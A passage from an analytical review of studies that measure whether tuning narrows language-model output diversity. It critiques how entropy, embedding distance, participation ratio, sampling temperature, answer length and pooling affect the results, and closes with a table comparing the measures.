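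According to the paper's summary, the share of true narrowing is under 10% on HumanEval, 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks and 83% on IFEval. The summary gives 38% for MBPP, but the paper's published distances imply 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think, so the 38% may be the share due to errors.

Quality control therefore explains nearly all of the fall on HumanEval and much less elsewhere. The structure of correct programs supports this. On HumanEval, the average structural difference between correct solutions was 0.53 for Think, compared with 0.59 for the base model. On MBPP, it was 0.59 for Think and 0.93 for the base model.

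The split also depends on what the checker tests. IFEval checks whether an answer obeys verifiable constraints, mostly on its format, and many answers with different content can satisfy the same constraint. Removing the answers that fail leaves most of the variety in content, so nearly all of the narrowing looks genuine. Stories have no such checker, so the method can't be applied to the task where people probably care most about variety.

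#### Different problems behind the averages

The two models' averages are also hard to compare because they cover different problems. The distance among correct outputs can be computed only when at least two of the 16 outputs are correct. On MATH-Geometry, the base model solved 50% of the problems at least once and Instruct solved 63%, so the base model's average leaves out more of the hard problems.

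The gap is much wider on HumanEval. The paper gives two inconsistent accuracies for the base model, 1.6% and 18%, but both are far below Instruct's 81%. If the base model solves mostly easy problems with a single obvious solution, its correct answers will look less varied than they would on the full set, and the estimated share of true narrowing will be too low. Comparing the models only on problems that both solved at least twice would remove this bias.

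Tuning can remove right answers along with wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the base model answered 28.5% of questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 19.3% for the tuned model Think and 19.6% for the tuned model Instruct. Single-attempt accuracy was at most about 10% for all three, so the scoring may have rejected some valid wordings, but the drop is hard to explain as tuning removing only bad answers.

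### Longer answers

Tuned models often write longer outputs than their base versions, and length affects entropy and embedding scores differently. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on four tasks. Each task had 100 prompts, with 100 outputs per prompt sampled at temperature 1 from the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

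The paper's main measure, canopy entropy, is the sequence entropy, including uncertainty about when to stop. For story prompts, the table compares it with the branching factor, which is the effective number of next tokens.

| Model | Branching factor, base to tuned | Sequence entropy, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.03 to 2.11 | 445 to 454 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.24 to 3.07 | 1,320 to 471 |
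| Gemma-3-12B | 8.68 to 2.16 | 692 to 892 |

Gemma's branching factor fell by 75% while its sequence entropy rose by 29%. The two figures are compatible because the tuned model's stories were much longer. Dividing the sequence entropy by the study's average entropy per token gives about 330 tokens per output before tuning and 1,120 after. Llama's outputs became shorter, from about 660 tokens to 440, so both of its figures fell.

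An increase of 200 nats in sequence entropy multiplies the effective number of complete strings by about 10⁸⁷. But Gemma's stories may only be longer versions of the same plots.

#### Entropy and meaning

Cheng and colleagues also measured the correlation between length and entropy per token among outputs to the same prompt. In most of the base models, longer outputs were more predictable per token. Tuning raised the correlation in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task. For Qwen on coding, it went from −0.41 to 0.61. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the tuned models' longer outputs keep conveying information instead of becoming repetitive.

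They then related entropy per token to semantic diversity, measured by the average distance between embeddings, adjusting for length. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy was associated with an increase in semantic diversity, on the log-odds scale, of 0.69 for base models and 2.01 for tuned ones. They concluded that tuned models turn uncertainty into differences in meaning more efficiently than base models do.

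Tuned models have a steeper slope, but this isn't evidence that tuning preserved diversity, because the same regression gives them an intercept 0.325 lower than that of base models. If we ignore the separate terms for length, the two lines cross about a quarter of a standard deviation above average entropy. The published branching factors suggest that all 12 tuned averages lie below that point. In that range, the regression predicts less semantic diversity for a tuned model than for a base model with the same entropy, though it doesn't measure how many modes either model has.

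#### Length inside an embedding

Length can also change an embedding score when the content stays the same. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. They calculated the average similarity among comments of each length.

With the BGE embedding model, average similarity between comments rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150 words. Mean pairwise distance fell by 29%, although the comments came from the same people and covered the same topics. With DeBERTa, similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and showed no steady trend.

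A study by Liu reported that conservative discussion on Reddit became more uniform after December 2022. Liu and Shu later replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, which removed any pattern in the content. The replacements still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. The same test would work for tuned models, given enough outputs of each length.

Karouzos and colleagues used mpnet, the least affected of the three, which makes their result more credible. Their check on length is weaker. They averaged over all models and showed that tasks with longer outputs weren't consistently more or less diverse, but a comparison between tasks can't show whether length explains a difference between the base model and a tuned one on the same task.

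### How much the common answer counts

Two scores can rank topics in nearly opposite orders even when they are computed from the same outputs and embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics. Time was the least diverse topic by average similarity within each model, but the most diverse by participation ratio and the second most diverse by effective rank.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain that average similarity measures how tightly the responses cluster, whereas participation ratio and effective rank measure how many directions the responses vary in around their average. Most metaphors compared time to a river, so the responses were close together. Since the average lies near the river metaphors, participation ratio and effective rank depend less on how dominant those metaphors are and more on how the rest of the responses differ.

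Simulated survey answers show the same conflict on a smaller scale. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared human answers to 15 questions with answers from two language models playing survey respondents. Gemini's answers had 87% of the variance of the human answers, and GPT-5-mini's had 62%. But the participation ratio was 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 9.67 for people. Gemini is therefore closer to people in variance, while GPT-5-mini is slightly closer in participation ratio.

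The participation ratio is a Hill number of order 2, calculated from each direction's share of the variance. How it ranks models therefore depends on the weight given to rare items, as the ranking of Models A and B does.

### Samples and settings

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt, which is enough to show that typical answers have become more alike, but not that any have disappeared. A mode absent from 16 samples could still have a probability of up to 17%, at 95% confidence. Sixteen samples from Model A contain only its dominant plot, and none of the other nine, 61% of the time.

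The number of attempts can also determine which model seems to have the wider range. Instruct solved more geometry problems than the base model within 16 attempts, but the base model might overtake it with more attempts, as base models often did in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

Temperature is harder to rule out as a cause than the researchers suggest. They sampled every model at 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the Olmo base model is 1. To check the effect, they ran the base model at both its recommended settings and the study's settings, and embedding distance was 11% lower on average at the study's settings. Since supervised fine-tuning had reduced Think's distance by 62%, they concluded that temperature couldn't explain the gap.

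But this check covered only the base model, and a low temperature has a larger effect on an uneven distribution. Suppose a base model writes two plots equally often, a tuned model writes them 90% and 10% of the time, and one token decides the plot. The chance that two stories have different plots is 0.5 for the base model at any temperature. For the tuned model, it is 0.18 at temperature 1 and 0.049 at 0.6. By this measure, the tuned model has 36% of the base model's diversity at temperature 1 but only 10% at 0.6. Sampling the tuned models at temperature 1 as well would show how much of the measured narrowing comes from this effect.

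### What goes into the pool

Karouzos and colleagues calculated each score within a prompt and then averaged over prompts. Other studies pool the answers to many prompts before calculating a score. If a model repeats a different plot for each of ten prompts, such as a pirate story for the first and a ghost story for the second, its effective number of plots is 1 within each prompt and 10 in the pool. Wright and colleagues pooled answers, so the rise in claim diversity they found doesn't rule out repetitive answers to each prompt.

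Pooling several ideas from one answer has a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses to a request for a metaphor about time. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23 when they counted every comparison in every response, but only 1.86 among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor. Another 132 responses offered several metaphors, and most of these came from five of the 15 models. Of the 37 different comparisons, 26 never appeared in a response with only one metaphor.

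Someone who reads a menu sees several metaphors, so 6.23 better describes the range of ideas that reaches users. The figure of 1.86 better describes the range of metaphors the models choose when they choose only one.

### Compared with what

What it means to call a model's answers narrow depends on what they are compared with. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated ones, so much of the similarity was inevitable. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) made a more informative comparison with human answers to the same prompts. It covered 23 language models and 13 languages, with about 90 human answers per language. On average, a model's answers were more alike than the human answers in every language and by every similarity measure in the study.

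That result is evidence of homogeneity, but it compares repeated answers from one model with answers from many people. One person who answered the same question dozens of times would probably repeat themselves too. Comparing a tuned model with people also can't show whether tuning caused the homogeneity, because that requires a comparison with the base model.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared generated teaching material with material written by human experts. Prompting for diversity and additional post-training could both raise diversity scores while the outputs became more concentrated in teaching practices the models already overused.

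Measures of diversity can give conflicting results even when outputs are grouped perfectly. Suppose experts use 20 practices equally often, while a model uses one practice 90% of the time, a second 6% and a third 4%. If a new prompt makes the model use the first two equally often and never the third, the effective number of practices rises from 1.48 to 2, but the number it actually uses falls from three to two. All its output now comes from two practices that it already used more often than the experts did.

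### What each measure can detect

In the table below, a measure counts as detecting support loss only if its result can distinguish the loss from reweighting.

| Measure | Does it detect reweighting? | Does it detect support loss? | What can fool it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level entropy and branching factor | Unreliably, because wording usually contributes far more than the choice of mode | No | Changes in wording or length, truncation |
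| Sequence entropy | Unreliably, for the same reason | No | Longer outputs |
| N-gram diversity | No | No | One idea in many wordings, loops within an answer |
| Contradiction score | Weakly | No | Unrelated details, incoherent answers |
| Semantic entropy and the Hill number of order 1 | Yes, mainly among fairly common modes | No | Grouping errors, removal of wrong answers, small samples |
| Mean pairwise distance | Yes, among the most common modes | No | Length, choice of embedding model, low temperature |
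| Vendi score of order 1 | Yes, among fairly common modes | No | Varied wording, similarity between modes, choice of embedding model |
| Number of modes seen or estimated | Partly, because modes that become rare drop out of the sample | Only for thresholds of about 3/n or higher, with n samples | Unequal coverage, truncation, false singletons |
| Pass@k with very large k | Yes, if the study reports each problem's success rate | For correct answers, at thresholds of about 3/k or higher, but not for methods | Lucky guesses, averages over problems, chance near the threshold |
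| Probability of a known answer under both models | Yes, if the score covers most of its wordings | Yes, on the same condition | Wordings or chains of reasoning left out of the sum |
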